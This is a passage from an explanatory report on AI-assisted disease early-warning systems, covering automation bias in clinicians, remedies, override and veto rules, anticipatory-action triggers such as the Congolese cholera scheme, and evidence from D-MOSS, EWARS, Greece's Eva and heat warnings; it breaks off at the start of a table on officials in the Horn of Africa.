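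More recent trials use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice for one group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

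*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. Their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the software has misled them.

People may defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether they thought it came from AI or from a radiologist. Replacing the software with a senior colleague would not remove this problem.

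Experts may also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access may have distrusted good answers or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did when testing it alone.

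Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports an experiment in which radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also overlooked that the AI was often using the same information as they were, and so counted it twice. The dengue officer would make the same mistake by raising the model's forecast to account for last month's heavy rain, which the model had already included.

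None of these clinical experiments tested epidemiologists reviewing outbreak alerts. Like a doctor, an epidemiologist often has to accept or reject a suggestion with incomplete information, so some automation bias is likely, though how much is harder to predict. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. But the mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely on expertise alone, because its participants were specialists doing a familiar task.

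Adjusting a forecast from 90 cases to 60 also differs from accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that health research has mostly tested yes-or-no decisions and that decisions on a continuous scale remain underexplored. Whether reviewers trust a tool too much or too little probably depends on the tool too. Where outbreaks are rare, most alerts may be false, and reviewers who see repeated false alarms are more likely to become too distrustful. They are more likely to become careless with a language model that has summarised outbreak reports correctly for months.

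### Remedies and their measured effects

There is some experimental evidence for showing uncertainty. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded (traffic-light) accuracy rating for each case, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

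The trial can't show which part of the display helped. Its result also differs from that of Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. One possible reason is that the doctors saw a rating for each case from several models, which may be more informative than one system's estimate of its own confidence. An agency could similarly try showing reviewers how much its forecasting models disagree about each district.

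*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of the AI's predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. In early warning, a false negative is a missed outbreak, so hiding a prediction when the model is unsure could be worse than showing it with a wide uncertainty range.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own estimate before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes it for doctors but does not test it. In forecasting, an estimate made beforehand is also independent of the model's, and therefore more useful when the two are averaged. Reviewers have time to do this for the few forecasts that might lead to spraying or a public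 warning, but not for thousands of data series a day.

Explanations alone have a poor record of improving decisions made with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on average, and the Pennsylvania officials were puzzled when the most important variables on their screen changed but the risk score did not. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind that average and found that the result may depend on feedback. When people saw explanations but were never told the right answers, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people were also told the right answers, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

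Only ten of the 74 papers gave people feedback on outcomes, and none compared groups with and without it. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that make this comparison. Feedback would plausibly help, since a reviewer who never learns which alerts were false cannot tell which explanations to trust.

The form of a model's explanation also affects how well experts use its advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Reasoning gives readers something to check, and in an outbreak alert, a statement such as "cases at the river clinic tripled after 3 March" is easier to check than a ranking of variables.

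Training has mixed results. The 20-hour AI course did not protect doctors from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little. Training in the subject itself may help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, found much less automation bias among doctors further along in their training, but it included only about 20 residents.

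Making disagreement easier may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. If an officer can accept an alert with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages acceptance.

### When an override is likely to help

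An override is most likely to help when the reviewer knows a specific fact that isn't in the model and can say how it should change the forecast. The evidence for this is strongest when reporting has changed. When Germany restricted testing, anyone who had read the announcement could expect reported cases to fall. The dengue officer had the same kind of advantage after learning that a clinic had entered three weeks of forms under one date.

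A new policy can also justify an override, as the German lockdown did. But Bosse and colleagues warn that a forecast may be unsuitable for policy decisions if forecasters have already allowed for a future measure. Suppose the dengue officer lowers the forecast from 90 cases to 60 because spray teams will probably go out. The director sees that 60 is below the threshold of 70 and cancels the spraying. The officer should leave the forecast at 90 and give a second forecast that assumes spraying.

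The evidence for overriding a model because of a new strain is weaker. If a different dengue serotype starts to spread, a model trained only on earlier years will probably forecast too few cases, and an epidemiologist who has seen the laboratory results will know why. But the chikungunya experts also had trouble predicting an unfamiliar epidemic. The reviewer can be fairly confident that cases will exceed the model's forecast, but not by how much, and should therefore raise the central forecast and widen the range around it.

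When officials know that a model leaves out people without prescriptions, or a district where few clinics report, they can avoid treating a low score as reassuring and look for other evidence from that place. Adjusting the score by guesswork does little good.

Overriding a model's forecast is more likely to do harm when the model already has the reviewer's information, or when the target follows an earlier indicator after a regular delay, as deaths follow cases. A general feeling that the forecast is too high is also a weak reason to override it, especially if the reviewer has no record of outperforming the model.

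An agency can build such a record by saving the original forecast, the reviewer's version and the reason for the change, then scoring both versions when the case counts arrive. Ten districts with weekly forecasts would give 520 comparisons a year, though neighbouring districts and consecutive weeks often share the same errors. The agency should separately score the weeks in which it acted on the forecast, because a successful response changes the count. If a model correctly warned of 90 cases and spraying then cut the number to about 60, a reviewer who had mistakenly lowered the forecast to 60 would score better than the model.

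## Who has the authority to act on or override a warning

An epidemiologist may correctly judge that a forecast is too high but lack the authority to change the response. In the dengue example, the officer could advise against spraying the whole district, but only the director could decide, and both knew this before the alert arrived. An agency that hasn't assigned this authority in advance has to do so while cases are rising.

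### What being in charge requires

The agency has to name the person who decides whether to act on a warning, and a deputy for nights and holidays. That person needs the legal power to order the response. A district director who can send out spray teams may have no power to close a market. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, point out that in the United States some emergency powers belong only to elected officials. Every state governor can declare an emergency, which can free money and suspend laws that slow the response.

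Legal power to act on or override a warning is of little use without time, competent staff and evidence. The decision-maker needs enough time between the alert and the deadline to make the necessary phone calls, and someone on the team who can tell a reporting fault from an outbreak. They also need to see the case counts and laboratory results behind the alert, not just its colour.

Officials should record their reasons whether they follow or reject an alert, so that accepting one takes at least as much work as rejecting it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that officials log their disagreements with a model so that its developers can use them in retraining. But if officials don't also record why they agreed, nobody can later tell whether they considered an alert or approved it automatically.

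Someone on duty must be able to stop the whole system. Overriding one alert leaves the software running, whereas stopping the system ends all automatic messages and returns staff to another method, such as comparing weekly counts with a printed table of thresholds. An agency can't stop the system in practice unless it has kept such a method available.

### Validating, deciding and answering for the decision

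The epidemiologist validates the alert by judging whether the rise is real and how certain that is. The official decides whether to act, based on that judgment and on money, staff and what residents will accept. The elected leader answers to the public for the result. One person may hold two of these roles in a small district, but the responsibilities remain separate.

Campbell and colleagues use a hypothetical influenza season to illustrate validation. A new, more severe strain appears, and the model underestimates the number of hospital patients. Epidemiologists review every forecast before it goes to the governor's office, so they notice the error within 48 hours. They correct the figures by hand and warn the decision-makers about the model's limits, but they don't decide how many beds to open.

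In large or highly visible emergencies, decisions often move from experts to elected leaders because the leaders are politically responsible or because only they have the necessary legal powers. Many of these leaders have little public health training. Under public scrutiny, they may also hesitate to back an AI recommendation if no agreed rules cover its use.

Mixing the roles of assessing a risk and choosing the response hides decisions. An epidemiologist who knows that the budget is empty might call a probable outbreak "unconfirmed", and the director would never learn that there was a decision to make. A governor who doesn't want to close schools might press for a lower risk rating. Anyone who reads the file later would conclude that the evidence was weak, when the measure was actually unwelcome. A leader should therefore be free to refuse a measure but not to change the assessment.

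### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose software shows an officer 60 alerts at 8 a.m. and sends them to clinics at 10 a.m. unless the officer objects. If a proper check takes 20 minutes of phone calls, the officer can check only six by then, and the other 54 go out unchecked on the officer's authority.

*Predicting pandemics, predicting people* does not count approval as meaningful oversight when it is given under time pressure or out of deference to the institution. It also warns that responsibility for harm can fall unfairly on the human operator, who becomes a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the vendor and the managers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

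If one of the 54 unchecked alerts is wrong, a spray team may go to the wrong neighbourhood while cases rise in another. The log records the officer's name and the time of approval, but not who set the two-hour deadline, chose a threshold that produces 60 alerts, or assigned only one officer to review them, so investigators who read only the log will probably blame the officer.

An agency can reduce this risk by also recording who set the threshold, deadline and staffing. It can measure how long reviewers spend on each alert and how often they reject one, to look for approvals given without real review. Supervisors could also occasionally insert false alerts. If reviewers regularly approve them, the reviewers need more time or fewer alerts.

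### The case for deciding in advance

Even people with time, staff and authority may wait too long. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has spent more than $150 million on cholera since 2005. *Cholera and the Case for Anticipatory Action*, by Katch, quotes the fund's chief, who found that the money often arrived at the peak of the epidemic. In Nigeria in 2021, the fund paid out $6 million after cases had passed 85,000. Payments made earlier in an outbreak were typically $1 million to $2 million, though some of those outbreaks might have stayed small anyway.

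Part of the delay is political. *Integrating anticipatory action in disease outbreak preparedness and response* (Alcayna, Kellerhaus and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments can be sensitive about suspected cases and slow to declare an outbreak. A trigger agreed in advance lets officials act without waiting for the declaration. They set the threshold, funding and measures before anyone knows which district will need them. If an official then acts on a false alarm, they can point to a rule that others also signed.

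Aid organisations first used such triggers for storms and droughts and call the approach anticipatory action. Alcayna and colleagues describe four kinds of trigger for disease. Case counts give the most certainty but the least warning, because people are already ill. Forecasts of extreme weather give three to ten days' warning, but not every flood leads to an outbreak. Tracking case counts together with risk factors such as displacement and overcrowding may give weeks. Outbreak forecasts that use seasonal climate predictions can give one to six months, but with a greater risk of false alarms and misses.

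When the paper appeared in July 2025, no humanitarian organisation had put a trigger based on outbreak forecasts into operation. The schemes already operating therefore show how people can commit themselves to a response in advance, but not how well this works when an AI model triggers it.

### A cholera trigger, step by step

The first outbreak scheme to operate in the humanitarian sector covers cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates emergency aid, drew up the framework in December 2022 with the government's cholera programme and aid agencies. They considered models that predict the start of an outbreak too unreliable a basis for releasing money, so they used weekly counts from each health zone.

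A zone meets the threshold when it has stayed at the highest of four alert levels for three weeks in a row and a laboratory has confirmed at least one case there in the previous month. The levels depend on suspected cases, deaths, or suspected cases relative to population. The highest level covers figures above the 99th percentile of records since January 2020 and weekly rises of more than fourfold. Either is presumably enough, because requiring both would mean cases had to more than quadruple three weeks in a row, for example from 10 to over 640.

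The original agreement set aside up to $3 million for two years, in four payments of at most $750,000 each. Two were for outbreaks in the five eastern and south-eastern provinces where cholera is always present, and one was for outbreaks elsewhere in the country. The fourth was for floods, displacement or other shocks in the five provinces, and could pay for measures before anyone fell ill.

The measures were also fixed beforehand. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, sends rapid-response teams to the homes of suspected patients and aims to reach 80% of cases within 48 hours. WHO supports treatment centres and teams that disinfect the patient's home and 20 others. Local judgement still matters once a zone reaches the threshold, because both agencies may then also spend the money in other zones that worry them.

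The government programme supplies the counts, OCHA's data centre monitors them and notifies the partners, and the Humanitarian Coordinator in the country informs the aid agencies. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, makes the final funding decision. The health ministry has no listed vote on the payment, but it could in practice block a payment by withholding the weekly counts.

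The framework's stop rule is its weakest part. The framework caps each payment, expires after two years and bars a second payment in the same or a neighbouring province for six months. These limits control spending, but none of them specifies when the teams should call off a response that turns out to be unnecessary.

### What the activation record shows

The scheme has released money six times. Katch describes payments for North and South Kivu in January 2023, Tanganyika in June 2023, North Kivu in March 2025, and Maniema and Tshopo in May 2025. CERF reports another for Kinshasa in July 2025, and Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action supports people at risk of a cholera outbreak* (2026) reports one for Haut-Lomami in February 2026. Rising case counts prompted all six. The original agreement's payment for floods and other shocks went unused, and CERF's recent description of the framework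 no longer lists those shocks as a separate scenario.

Katch, who works for OCHA, reports good results. In the first activation, teams responded to 85% of suspected cases within 24 hours and 93% within 48 hours, well above the target. Cases fell between February and May 2023, and only 0.27% of patients in the targeted zones died. In Tanganyika, cases fell below the epidemic threshold in all five zones.

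The speed is impressive, but the evidence that the trigger caused the improvement is weak, because Katch does not compare the targeted zones with any others. The national death rate among cases was also falling. According to ReliefWeb, it dropped from 1.6% in 2022 (296 deaths among 18,507 cases) to 0.5% in roughly the first half of 2023 (102 deaths among 18,844 cases). The targeted zones did better than the national average, but they can account for only part of the national drop.

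Another cause may have been vaccination. *A simulation-based policy analysis of anticipatory action for cholera outbreaks* (Loo, Rajah and colleagues, 2025) models the response in Nyiragongo, the zone that triggered the first payment. It includes a vaccination campaign that began in mid-January 2023 and covered 52% of about 540,000 people. It also dates the government's outbreak declaration to 14 December 2022, the day the Humanitarian Coordinator signed the framework, so the first payment came after the official declaration.

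Loo and colleagues then simulated what an earlier start might have achieved. In their model, cases reached 15 a day on 25 October 2022, 50 days before the declaration. Acting on that date reduced total infections by 24% after three months (95% interval 16% to 35%) and by 28% after six. After 15 months the difference was only 2%, because the emergency measures had ended and people were again susceptible. A trigger may therefore give more time for vaccination and providing safe water, but it can't replace them.

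The simulation probably overstates the value of speed. Only the early response included teams that visit the area around each case, so part of the benefit may come from the teams. The threshold of 15 cases a day is also simpler than the three-week rule in the framework. A better test would compare real zones that narrowly reached the trigger with those that narrowly missed it.

The payments did not prevent a national crisis. The country had more than 71,800 suspected cases and over 2,000 deaths in 2025, according to New Vision (2026), and Global Issues' *Cholera spreads across borders in West and Central Africa* (2026) reports a further 30,400 cases and nearly 700 deaths by August 2026. Three payments totalling $2.25 million, which reached about 400,000 people in 2025, could hardly have stopped an epidemic on that scale, so the national toll is little evidence of whether they helped in the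 places that received them.

### Bad data and events outside the rule

The trigger requires three weeks of high counts and a laboratory result. This guards against a single batch of late forms setting off a payment, but a zone that can't get samples to a laboratory may never qualify. The national cholera database also runs two to three weeks behind, so outside the five provinces where cholera is always present, a payment can come at least five to six weeks after a surge starts. An online database shortens this delay in the five provinces.

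The threshold can also change over time. OCHA's 2022 rule recalculates the percentiles every three months from all records since 2020. If the current version still does so, the huge epidemic of 2025 will raise the 99th percentile, and the next outbreak will have to be larger to trigger any funding. Vietnam avoids this by leaving epidemic years out of its dengue threshold calculations.

Some trigger rules fail when events take an unexpected course. *Co-creating a trigger model for cholera anticipatory action in Cameroon* (van den Homberg, Drooglever Fortuyn and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme with two stages. Five suspected cases or one confirmed case trigger the second stage, but only if the first is already active. A sudden cluster would therefore not trigger the second stage where the first had never begun.

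Even a sensible limit can block a needed response. The Congolese rule barred payments in neighbouring provinces within six months of each other. Read literally, it would have blocked the May 2025 payment to Maniema and Tshopo, because both border North Kivu, which had received money in March. The payment went ahead, and a renewed framework was in force by then, so officials had either relaxed the limit or read it more narrowly.

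Some schemes use a second source of information. In Haiti, the storm trigger depends on forecasts of wind and rain, but CERF also accepts satellite rainfall data and observed wind, so that people still get help if the forecast misses the storm. A heat protocol for Dhaka uses a second source to guard against false alarms. It requires the Bangladeshi weather service and at least one of two international models to forecast 38°C for two days or more, with a heat index of 38, according to the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC).

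Paying in stages limits the cost of a false alarm. The Sri Lanka Red Cross has a dengue protocol worth 219,999 Swiss francs. IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol* (2025) assigns 65% of this to preparation and stocks, and the remaining 77,140 francs to the response. IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol Activation* (2026) gives the trigger date as 2 June 2026. Anticipation Hub's *The Sri Lanka Red Cross Society acts to contain a dengue outbreak* reports that the response money followed automatically once caseloads passed the threshold. If the alarm had been false, the preparation would still have been useful for the next outbreak.

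### What a veto costs

Experts have some control over triggers because they write the rules. They chose the Congolese indicators and revised the framework after two years. Defenders of triggers argue that this role, along with the power to veto a rule's use, keeps experts in charge. But the people who write a rule can't examine the particular outbreak that later sets it off, and the staff who can examine it may be unable to change the rule between revisions.

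It is also unclear whether the Emergency Relief Coordinator can still veto a payment once a warning is issued. OCHA's framework gives the coordinator the final decision, while CERF describes an automated process that pays for projects approved in advance. Both can be true if the coordinator's approval comes months earlier. In 2025, CERF allocated $6 million to the Philippines within two minutes of a storm warning. That is too little time to assess a forecast, so the decision to pay must have come before the warning.

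A real veto takes time to exercise, and how much that delay matters depends on the lead time. If cholera cases double every week, they grow eightfold during the three weeks that the Congolese rule requires. A one-day review then adds about 10% to the daily number of new cases, a modest increase to accept for catching a serious data error. One day matters even less for dengue in Sri Lanka, where the expected lead time is two to four weeks. The heat protocol in Dhaka allows only two to three days, so the same review would use a third to a half of that time.

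A veto should lapse after a set number of hours, because one with no deadline would bring back the hesitation that the trigger was meant to prevent. The person who uses it should have to give a reason from a short list, such as faulty data or danger to staff, but not political embarrassment. When the lead time is very short, the agency can let cheap measures start at once and keep the veto for expensive or harmful ones.

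A veto can stop a response to a false alarm, but it can't start a response to an outbreak that the rule missed. The official who holds the veto therefore also needs the power to release some money without an alert, for example after a credible call from a village doctor.

### A sample protocol for one alert level

The protocol below is an untested illustration for a middle-level ("amber") dengue alert in the imagined district of half a million people. It allows 48 hours from alert to decision, a day less than WHO's guide allows for the review alone. The district can use the cost-loss rule to adjust the threshold.

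| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Alert, Monday noon | The forecast for the week starting a month later exceeds 70 cases, and at least 35 of the 40 clinics have reported. If fewer have reported, the dengue officer calls the missing clinics that day. |
| Validation, by Tuesday 4 p.m. | The dengue officer or a named deputy writes down an estimate before opening the forecast, then calls the clinics and the hospital laboratory. The officer reports the rise as real, false or uncertain, with reasons. |
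| Decision, by Wednesday noon | The district health director or a named deputy chooses the measures and records the reason, whether or not it matches the officer's advice. |
| No decision by the deadline | Extra testing and inspections of water containers begin, with money already set aside. Spraying and public warnings still need the director's signature. |
| Veto | The director may stop the automatic measures before the deadline because of faulty data, danger to staff or a response already under way. |
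| Action without an alert | The director may release up to half of the reserved money on a credible report from a clinic or a resident. |
| End of the response | Teams stop when two weekly counts in a row are below 50, or when the laboratory finds no dengue in 20 samples from suspected patients. Unspent money goes back to the reserve. |
| Shutdown of the software | The officer or the director can stop all automatic messages with one phone call. Staff then compare weekly counts with a printed table of thresholds. |
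| Public accountability | The provincial governor receives the assessment and the decision on Wednesday. The governor may add or refuse measures within the law and must explain this publicly, but may not change the assessment. |

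## Whether warnings change what health agencies do

A district can have a good forecast and a clear protocol and still do what it would have done anyway. Accurate warnings are therefore not enough for an early-warning system to help. Officials also have to see the warnings in time, take them into account, and act earlier or differently than they would have without them. Those actions then have to reduce illness or deaths.

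Suppose a system correctly warns of 75 outbreaks in every 100. Officials read 80% of these warnings in time and fund a response to half of those. In 60% of the funded cases, teams arrive before the outbreak has spread widely. Only 18 of the 100 outbreaks get a timely response because of a warning. Raising the system's sensitivity from 75% to 90% would add about four more. Funding a response to 80% of the warnings that officials read, instead of half, would add about eleven.

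Most research measures only accuracy. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of AI systems that track infections caught in hospital. The models usually performed well, but few studies had looked at workload, cost or effects on patients.

### D-MOSS in Vietnam

D-MOSS has given Vietnamese health officials a monthly dengue forecast for each of the country's 63 provinces since June 2019. Each forecast covers the next six months and includes the probability that cases will exceed an outbreak threshold, which the user picks from four options. D-MOSS combines statistical models that use past cases, satellite data and seasonal climate forecasts, so it is not AI in the sense of machine learning.

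*Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* measures how accurate the forecasts were in real use up to September 2022. Their error was 18% smaller than that of a forecast based on each province's seasonal average, with an advantage of 15% one month ahead and 27% six months ahead. But there were many false alarms. When the researchers counted any probability above 50% as an alert, only 17% to 41% of alerts were right in four decision-making situations drawn from 2020. D-MOSS also missed the unusually early outbreak of 2022. Dengue peaked in June in 31 provinces that year, and the system forecast the June peak in only one of them, a month ahead.

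Much less is known about how officials use the forecasts. The national dengue guidelines have included D-MOSS since November 2020, but nobody systematically records whether local officials consult it. Discussions at project workshops suggest that they mostly use it to plan measures for the following month. If so, they make little use of the forecasts for five and six months ahead, which improve most on the seasonal average. This may be because a district officer can send out spray teams at a month's notice, while a six-month warning mainly helps someone who controls next season's budget.

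Some officials say that the forecasts affect their work. In *Why D-MOSS works for me*, published by the system's developer, HR Wallingford, an epidemiologist at a regional institute describes combining the forecasts with existing dengue control procedures. HR Wallingford also quotes a national official who planned to train district staff in mosquito surveillance and spraying in light of the forecasts. The company has an incentive to choose favourable testimony, but these accounts at least describe specific uses.

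HR Wallingford's *Dengue forecasting MOdel Satellite-based System* reports that Vietnam's National Institute of Hygiene and Epidemiology credits the D-MOSS forecasts with helping it avoid wasting resources on provinces with few predicted cases. This use is risky when the forecasts are too low. In the 2020 test, D-MOSS underestimated dengue in the provinces of Son La and Kon Tum, so an agency that followed the forecasts strictly would have sent them too little help.

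### InfoDengue and Brazil's emergency declarations

Brazil's InfoDengue combines reported cases with weather data and internet searches to produce weekly maps of transmission risk for municipal and state health departments. Its core methods are also conventional statistics. According to Costa and colleagues, departments can respond to a higher risk by treating more breeding sites with larvicide, inspecting more homes and moving staff and supplies to the highest-risk areas. This description doesn't cover how often departments take these steps.

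The 2024 epidemic, with more than six million probable cases, offers some indirect evidence. *Early Warning Systems and Emergency Declarations During Brazil's Largest Dengue Outbreak* (Barberia, Boing and colleagues, 2026) compares the dates when states and state capitals declared a public health emergency with weekly risk levels that the researchers calculated afterwards from reported cases and deaths. Declaring an emergency gives these governments access to extra money and more freedom in spending it. The researchers did not use InfoDengue's alerts or any AI.

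Of Brazil's 27 states (including the Federal District), 24 reached the highest level, "epidemic". Eleven of them declared an emergency, always after reaching that level, and 13 never did. The declarations came 3 to 19 weeks after the state first reached at least "alert", the second-highest level. Bahia, a state with a high burden of disease, made no declaration.

These delays probably overstate how slowly officials reacted to what they knew. Barberia and colleagues used risk criteria that the health ministry published in 2025, so no governor had that exact warning in 2024. A state can also send out spray teams without declaring an emergency. In six states, the calculated level was "alert" or "epidemic" in all 48 weeks that the researchers classified. An official could see from such a warning that the year was bad, but would get little help from it in deciding when to act.

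The reasons for the delays are also uncertain. States with longer runs of high-risk weeks were more likely to declare an emergency, but the count includes weeks after the declaration, so it can't show that officials were waiting for more evidence. Barberia and colleagues suggest that some managers expected their existing resources to be enough, or expected help from a higher level of government. Others may have feared that a declaration would make them look unable to cope in an election year. The analysis found no significant effect of political alignment or re-election plans, but it covered only 27 states and 27 capitals and could easily have missed one.

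### EWARS in Mexico

The Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue sends alarms to health districts and links them to a set response. It predicts outbreaks from case, weather and mosquito data, using ordinary regression models rather than machine learning. WHO uses a different system with the same abbreviation, the Early Warning, Alert and Response System, in emergencies. *Early warning and response system for dengue outbreaks* (Sanchez Tejeda, Benitez-Valladares and colleagues, 2023) describes how Mexico built the dengue system into its national surveillance platform, and notes that evidence on the impact of such tools is scarce.

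Two alarms in a row call for an initial response, in which the district informs the authorities and treats areas with a history of high transmission. A third consecutive alarm calls for an early response, which includes spraying around cases and mobilising residents. If an outbreak lasts more than three weeks, the district activates its full emergency plan.

*Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* (Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues, 2021) reports what districts did after alarms in 2017. Eleven of the 20 districts using the tool had alarms, and two of those eleven then had outbreaks. The table shows the average share of a district's homes that control teams reached each week.

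| Measure | Districts | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larval control** | Nine without an outbreak | 4.93% | 4.48% |
| | Two with an outbreak | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| **Indoor spraying** | Nine without an outbreak | 0.29% | 0.59% |
| | Two with an outbreak | 0.01% | 0.06% |

The two districts with outbreaks stepped up larval control only after cases had crossed the outbreak threshold, while most of the others started earlier. Benitez-Valladares and colleagues conclude that a timely response helped to prevent outbreaks. But the nine districts without outbreaks were reaching about 15 times as many homes as those two before the alarm, so the alarm can't have caused that difference. Their larval control fell slightly afterwards. If mosquito control prevented outbreaks, the routine work probably contributed more than the response to the alarm, although indoor spraying did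 double.

It is also unclear whether the nine alarms without outbreaks were successes or false alarms. The researchers also count an alarm as correct if an outbreak would have followed without intervention, which nobody can observe. If all nine were false, only two of the eleven alarms were right. The most telling comparison may be within the state of Nuevo León, which contains the two districts with outbreaks and Monterrey, which had none. Before the alarm, Monterrey's teams carried out larval control in 0.93% of homes a week, not much more than the 0.51% in San Nicolás, where an outbreak followed.

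Benitez-Valladares and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether EWARS prevents outbreaks, which they say would typically require randomised trials. A health ministry could run one by randomly choosing which districts receive the alarms first, then comparing control work and case numbers across districts.

Indonesia is adding AI models to its own alert system, also called EWARS. The models will combine routine health records with environmental data. AI4D's *Indonesia’s AI-Powered Early Warning and Response System* lists aims such as earlier detection and faster decisions but gives no results. In Climate Change AI's *AI for Pandemic and Epidemic Preparedness in a Warming World*, the leaders of a research network for the Global South include Indonesia among the countries where their teams are still developing tools.

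### Border testing in Greece

The clearest case of AI changing what an agency did comes from Greece in the summer of 2020. The country had reopened to tourists but could test only some of them for COVID-19, so it used a reinforcement learning system called Eva to decide whom to test. *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes* (Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues, 2025) explains that Eva sorted travellers into high-risk, low-risk and low-information groups and gave priority to the first and last. Testing high-risk travellers finds infections, while testing low-information travellers shows whether their group is also high-risk, which improves the next day's choices.

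Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021), who developed Eva, estimate in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. They also estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based only on the case, death or test-positivity rates of each traveller's country.

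Greece did not run an alternative testing policy at the same time, so these comparisons rely on modelled scenarios. The developers also evaluated their own system. Still, the advantage over random testing is large, and the outcome, a positive test, is easy to count. The figures do not show how many infections inside Greece the extra positive tests prevented.

Eva's output was also easier to act on than a dengue forecast. It was an instruction to test particular people, and the border staff had the tests and the authority to do so. A dengue officer who receives a forecast still has to persuade someone to pay for the response.

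### Heat warnings and deaths

Studies of heat warnings offer better evidence on deaths, although the warning systems they examined used ordinary weather forecasts and fixed rules, not AI. Because agencies issue warnings on the most dangerous days, a simple comparison of days with and without warnings would make warnings appear to increase deaths.

*Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality in 20 US cities* (Weinberger, Zanobetti and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by comparing deaths on equally hot days in the same city, with and without alerts, between 2001 and 2006. Such days exist because forecasts are imperfect. Across the 20 cities, deaths were 0.5% lower on days with alerts, with a 95% interval from 2.8% lower to 1.9% higher, so the alerts had no clear effect.

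Philadelphia was the only city with a statistically significant reduction in deaths, of 4.4%, or about 45 deaths a year if the alerts were the cause. This may be a real effect of how that city responds to heat, but even if alerts had no effect in any city, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of 20 cities would show a significant benefit.

Benmarhnia, Bailey and colleagues (2016) studied the whole heat plan that Montreal introduced in 2004 in *A Difference-in-Differences Approach to Assess the Effect of a Heat Action Plan on Heat-Related Mortality*. They took the change in deaths on hot days after that year and subtracted the change on cooler summer days, which removes trends that affect both, such as better hospital care. They estimate that the plan reduced deaths on hot days, especially among older people and in neighbourhoods with less education. The estimate would be wrong if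 something else, such as more air conditioning, had made hot days safer after 2004.

The Montreal plan included practical help as well as warnings. The two studies used different methods in different places, so they don't prove that the help made the difference. But this evidence gives an agency little reason to expect fewer deaths if it only issues heat alerts.

### Faster detection in Africa

WHO's African office claims that epidemic intelligence cut detection time from seven days to two. It based this on a before-and-after comparison, without a control group of countries that kept their existing methods.

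In the same interview with ICT&health, the WHO official describes other changes: a shared reporting platform in 43 countries, a telephone-based system for sorting alerts, more laboratories and new testing equipment. In addition, 44 of the region's 47 countries now use EIOS, which scans news and social media. If the measured time ends when a laboratory confirms the disease, faster testing alone could account for several of the five days. The mix of outbreaks also matters, because staff detect a new cluster sooner in a province where they are already looking for Ebola.

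Countries usually adopt such tools at different times, so WHO could test the claim by checking whether detection sped up in each country soon after it began using EIOS, and not in countries that had not yet adopted it. That pattern would make the software a more likely cause, but it would not show whether teams also reached the outbreak five days earlier.

### What officials in the Horn of Africa say they need

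Cornell, Kankya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a climate-sensitive disease forecasting tool in the Horn of Africa*, asked the likely users of a forecasting tool about their work before the tool was finished. In 2024 and 2025, they interviewed 63 people from government, aid organisations and research in four countries, and held seven focus groups with 57 participants across three of those countries (all but Kenya).

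| Country (people interviewed) | Use climate or environmental data | Say climate or disease data form part of decisions | Use output from models |
|---|---|---|---|
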